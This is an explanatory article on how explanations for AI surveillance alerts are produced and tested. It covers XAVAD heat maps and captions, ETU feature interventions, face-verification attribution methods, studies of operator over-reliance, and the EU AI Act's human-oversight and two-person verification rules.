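Surveillance systems with published figures for both the speed and the quality of their explanations are hard to find. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) describes one, XAVAD, which is designed for video in which a solid colour covers every person's body. When a separate detector raises an alert, XAVAD produces a category in 0.065 seconds, a heat map in 0.125 seconds and a short description in 1.3 seconds, for a total of about 1.5 seconds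 on a data-centre graphics card.

XAVAD computes the heat map from gradients through CLIP's vision transformer. CLIP shrinks each image before processing it, which can make a distant gun disappear. XAVAD therefore cuts the frame into overlapping patches, uses CLIP to find the patch that best matches the suspected category, and computes the heat map only there. Asres and colleagues tested this on computer-generated surveillance images with guns or knives. They drew boxes around the highlighted areas and used average precision, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well these matched the labelled boxes.

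| Version | Time | Peak memory | Guns | Knives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of the whole frame | 0.180 s | 8.0 GB | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Heat map of the best patch | 0.125 s | 2.0 GB | 0.569 | 0.589 |
| Best patch, people covered | – | – | 0.318 | 0.375 |
| Best patch, people covered but weapons and bags left visible | – | – | 0.430 | 0.582 |

The patch method is faster and more accurate. Covering people protects their privacy but often hides a weapon held against the body. A segmentation model that leaves weapons visible recovers some or nearly all of the lost accuracy. The scoring is lenient, since an overlap of 10% can count as a match. When the boxes had to overlap by at least 50%, average precision fell to 0.180 for guns and 0.088 for knives, even when no one was covered.

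The best descriptions scored 0.42 on one set of videos and 0.38 on another for similarity in meaning to reference descriptions. On this scale, unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. Covering people in the videos lowered the scores only slightly.

None of these measurements tests whether the explanation is causal. The heat map shows why CLIP matched the frame to "a person holding a gun", but a different model raised the alert. If that detector reacted to someone running and CLIP mistook an umbrella for a gun, the operator would see the umbrella highlighted and not learn what triggered the alert. Removing the highlighted object and rerunning the detector would reveal the mismatch.

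XAVAD can catch some disagreements without this test, because the model that writes the description also classifies the scene as normal or abnormal. If it classifies the scene as normal, the operator has a reason to be sceptical. But even when the two models agree, they may be reacting to different things.

### Intervening on a detector's input

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev gave Holmes-VAU, a vision-language system that detects and describes anomalies, a robbery video and told it to ignore a person in the scene. The caption changed but still mentioned the person, and the anomaly score stayed almost the same. This test used only one video, but they also point out that such systems usually produce captions and scores in separate branches, so the score does not depend on the caption.

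Their own method, ETU, intervenes on the detector's input. Most anomaly detectors receive features from a separate, pretrained image or video encoder instead of raw pixels. ETU converts these features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as a man, a swung bat and a broken window. A second network then regenerates the features, once from the complete graph and once with some parts removed. The frozen detector scores both versions, and the difference between the scores is the measured effect of the removed parts. Because ETU changes the features, the encoder doesn't have to run again, much as cached ablation avoids re-running a planner's image backbone.

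D'Amicantonio and Bondarev applied the same interventions to six detectors, using features from CLIP. Removing the chains that lead to an outcome changed every detector's score far more than removing the same number of random parts, although both removals changed the features by about the same amount. This control resembles the shuffled ablations for image classifiers and makes it unlikely that the detectors were merely reacting to damaged input.

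The result still depends on ETU's training, which pushed the numerical summary of a graph without its outcomes away from the summary of the complete graph. Without this step, removing outcomes had no more effect than removing random parts. The paper therefore interprets the effect cautiously, as the score's dependence on content that the graph controls rather than as the clean removal of a concept.

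ETU also can't test for the background shortcut. Its training makes the summary ignore parts of the graph that don't lead to an outcome, so removing them has almost no effect, whether or not the detector relies on them. An engineer who suspects that a detector relies on dark car parks would have to edit the background directly.

### Matching faces and bodies

Face verification offers a clearer comparison of speed and fidelity, although the available timings are for convolutional networks. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to explain why a model judges that two photographs show the same person. It scores each method by insertion and deletion curves, with the similarity between the two faces as the output. The table shows the results on a standard set of photographs and the time per pair on an ordinary processor.

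| Method | Time | Score while adding regions (higher is better) | Score while removing regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Gradients | 0.52 s | 0.660 | 0.481 |
| Covering parts of the face | 61 s | 0.787 | 0.282 |
| Model built from patches | 0.29 s | 0.822 | 0.199 |

The gradient method was no better than a random order when adding regions, though it found regions whose removal mattered. Covering parts of the face gave a much better explanation but needed 2,260 forward passes. At a minute per pair, this is too slow for every comparison at a busy entrance, but it may be acceptable for the few matches that could lead to someone being stopped.

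The patch model adds up similarities between small parts of the two faces, so its explanation is part of its calculation. It recognised faces about as accurately as the standard model. But like CAT-XPLAIN, it can't explain the decisions of a system already in use, and its scores in the table describe its own behaviour. The comparison also used only pairs that showed the same person, whereas an operator needs the explanation most when two different people look alike.

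Research on re-identification with transformers has so far examined what the models encode more than what they use. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AttriBE*, trained a second network to measure how strongly a model's features encode attributes such as gender, pose and body mass index. Body shape remained strongly encoded but, as with any probe, this doesn't show that a match depended on it. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025) comes closer to showing what a model uses. It divides the features among modules that each specialise in one attribute, so researchers can examine how much each attribute contributes.

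### Do explanations help operators reject false alerts?

When false alarms are frequent, operators trust the system less and so respond to alerts more slowly or less often, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes. An explanation that helps operators quickly recognize a false alert could therefore improve their response to real ones. Evidence on whether explanations do this is mixed and comes mostly from tasks other than video surveillance.

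Industrial visual inspection is one of the tasks closest to video surveillance. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with an AI system that could highlight suspicious areas. They did better when the system was right, but worse or no better when it was wrong. They showed little sign of over-relying on it.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that when people and AI were about equally good at a task, earlier experiments found that adding explanations to the AI's answer had no further benefit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content, which is a particular risk with fluent captions.

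Extra information can also confuse reviewers. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people checked the boxes that an AI system had drawn around faces in video. The researchers labeled the boxes "Certain" or "Uncertain" to help them, but found that this made the task more complicated and confusing. *XGuardian* (2026) tested explanations for alerts about cheating in a video game. The explanations may have made reviewers less confident in one of two false alerts, but the study had only four reviewers and six cases.

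The order in which operators receive information may matter more than the amount. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to form their own judgment before seeing it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that giving reasons why the AI might be wrong also reduces over-reliance. A control room could apply both ideas by showing operators the video clip first, asking for a quick judgment, and only then showing the heat map and an innocent interpretation, such as that a dark object may be an umbrella.

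In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), volunteers who did not know the algorithm's decision detected some of the false matches made by commercial face recognition systems. They caught fewer when the matching threshold was stricter, likely because a strict threshold filters out the obvious errors and leaves pairs of people who really do look alike. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the number of false alerts but makes the remaining ones harder for a person to reject.

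### What the EU AI Act requires

Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist, is high-risk under the EU AI Act unless the Act prohibits it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system.

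Under an additional rule for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller with their passport photograph.

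These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the start date for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

The Act doesn't require a causal explanation for each alert. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account where available, and sets no standard for their fidelity or speed. A compliant system could therefore include a heat map that nobody has tested by intervention. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions, but it doesn't require an account of what happened inside the network.

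The two-person rule protects people only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%, but if both first see the same persuasive heat map and make the same errors, both will accept 20%. "Separately verified" should therefore mean that each reviewer compares the images before seeing the explanation or the other reviewer's answer.
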